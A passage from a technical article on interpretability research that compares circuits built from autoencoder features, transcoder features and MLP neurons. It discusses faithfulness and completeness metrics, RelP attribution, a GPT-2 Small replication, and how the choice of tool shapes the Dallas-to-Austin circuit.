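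Looking for features with similar decoder directions would not have found the missing ones. On the prompts where another feature came first, that feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with either of the main two in only 6% of cases, while nearly a quarter of all features in the autoencoder reached that level. Two features can promote the same token even if their directions are at right angles. For example, if the output weights for "E" are (0.6, 0.8), a feature with direction (1, 0) adds 0.6 to the logit for "E" and one with direction (0, 1) adds 0.8.

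Feature absorption could explain part of the pattern. But a narrow feature that had absorbed the first letter would have to include the first-letter direction in its own direction, so it should be noticeably similar to the general feature. Alternatively, the model may have backup features that promote "E" when the main ones do not. The experiment covered only one letter, one layer and one autoencoder, and did not test either explanation.

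The features that take over on different words might all have the same role without ever firing together. Co-activation and ADAG's score would both separate them.

### Circuits made of neurons

The size of a circuit depends heavily on the unit chosen to build it, and features are only one option. Researchers had mostly assumed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful. The ADAG team used neurons because of its own earlier result, from January 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B could be about as small and accurate as circuits made of autoencoder features.

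They tested this on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}$$

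where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. They then did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest intact, and called the result completeness. On this measure, unlike the graph score of the same name, a perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it can do the task.

If the full model scores 5, the fully averaged model 1, the circuit alone 4.6 and the model without the circuit 1.2, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. Because the formula compares averages, a circuit could have a faithfulness close to 1 even if it scored too high on some prompts and too low on others.

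Two changes made the neuron circuits small. One was that Arora and colleagues used the activations inside each MLP, before its output weights, where earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output. The nonlinear step inside the MLP acts on each neuron separately, so one active neuron counts as one unit. After the output weights, that neuron's effect is spread over thousands of coordinates, none of which has special meaning. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

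The team also switched the attribution method from integrated gradients to RelP. Integrated gradients takes several backward passes and can be noisy. RelP treats attention patterns, normalisation and the gates inside the MLP as fixed, and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with the autoencoder features. The final tests ran on the original model, so a poor approximation during attribution could not inflate the scores.

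Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, the team needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. A circuit with few units can therefore still have too many edges for a person to read as a diagram.

The team also traced the question about the state containing Dallas in the chat version of the model. Of the 257 neurons with high attribution, they chose 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital.

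### Features without readable connections

A replication on GPT-2 Small tested whether the connections between features explain individual predictions. It used a gradient-based algorithm that scores each autoencoder feature by its contribution to the loss, scores each connection by how much one feature affects the other's contribution, and corrects for indirect paths. In a good circuit, a reader should be able to start from the feature that most directly supports the predicted token and trace its causes backwards.

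This mostly failed. The most important feature before the output clearly matched the model's top prediction for only two of five well-known phrases. Those predictions were a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the most important feature promoted code. Even in the two successful cases, the features most strongly connected to the top one were uninformative. One was the same feature for casual exclamations both times, and the others had no clear meaning.

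The author concluded that autoencoders trained separately at each point in the network cannot be joined into full explanations, and that researchers probably need features that span several layers. The test used only five prompts, which is not much evidence for a general claim. It also relied on whether a person could understand the features, so the edges might have been causally accurate but unreadable. In the same model, however, ablating features that kept one clear meaning across layers had sensible effects.

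Arora and colleagues' results also raise doubt about whether units need to span layers. Each neuron belongs to a single layer, yet the groups for the Dallas question resemble those that earlier researchers found with cross-layer transcoders. But people chose and sorted the 23 neurons after reading the earlier work, so the resemblance partly reflects what they were looking for. The interventions are better evidence of a common structure, because the researchers who ran them could not choose how the model would answer.

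### How much depends on the tool

There are now three circuits for the Dallas question: a hand-made one of 21 transcoder features, an automatically made one of 458, and a hand-picked one of 23 neurons. All three contain groups that represent Texas and groups that promote Austin, but they differ in how many units these groups contain and how the units are connected. The most consistent finding is therefore a rough sequence of steps from the city to the state to the capital.

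Some of the variation clearly comes from the tools rather than the model. Measuring an MLP before or after its output weights changes circuit size a hundredfold, even though the network's computation is the same. Deng and colleagues also tried their method on translation, again in Gemma 2 2B but using transcoders instead of autoencoders. They recovered some of the language features that other researchers had chosen by hand, but only about 27% of the swaps succeeded, compared with averages of 64–98% in their main experiments.

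The two Dallas circuits made of transcoder features come from Gemma 2 2B, while the neuron circuit comes from Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between the circuits could come partly from the models. A stricter comparison would apply all the tools to one model and compute the total vector that each tool's "Texas" group adds to the residual stream. If these vectors were similar and had the same effect when swapped, the groups would capture the same representation at that step, even if the tools divided it into different units. Researchers could then compare the connections by removing each "Texas" group and measuring how much this weakened the "say Austin" groups found by the other tools.
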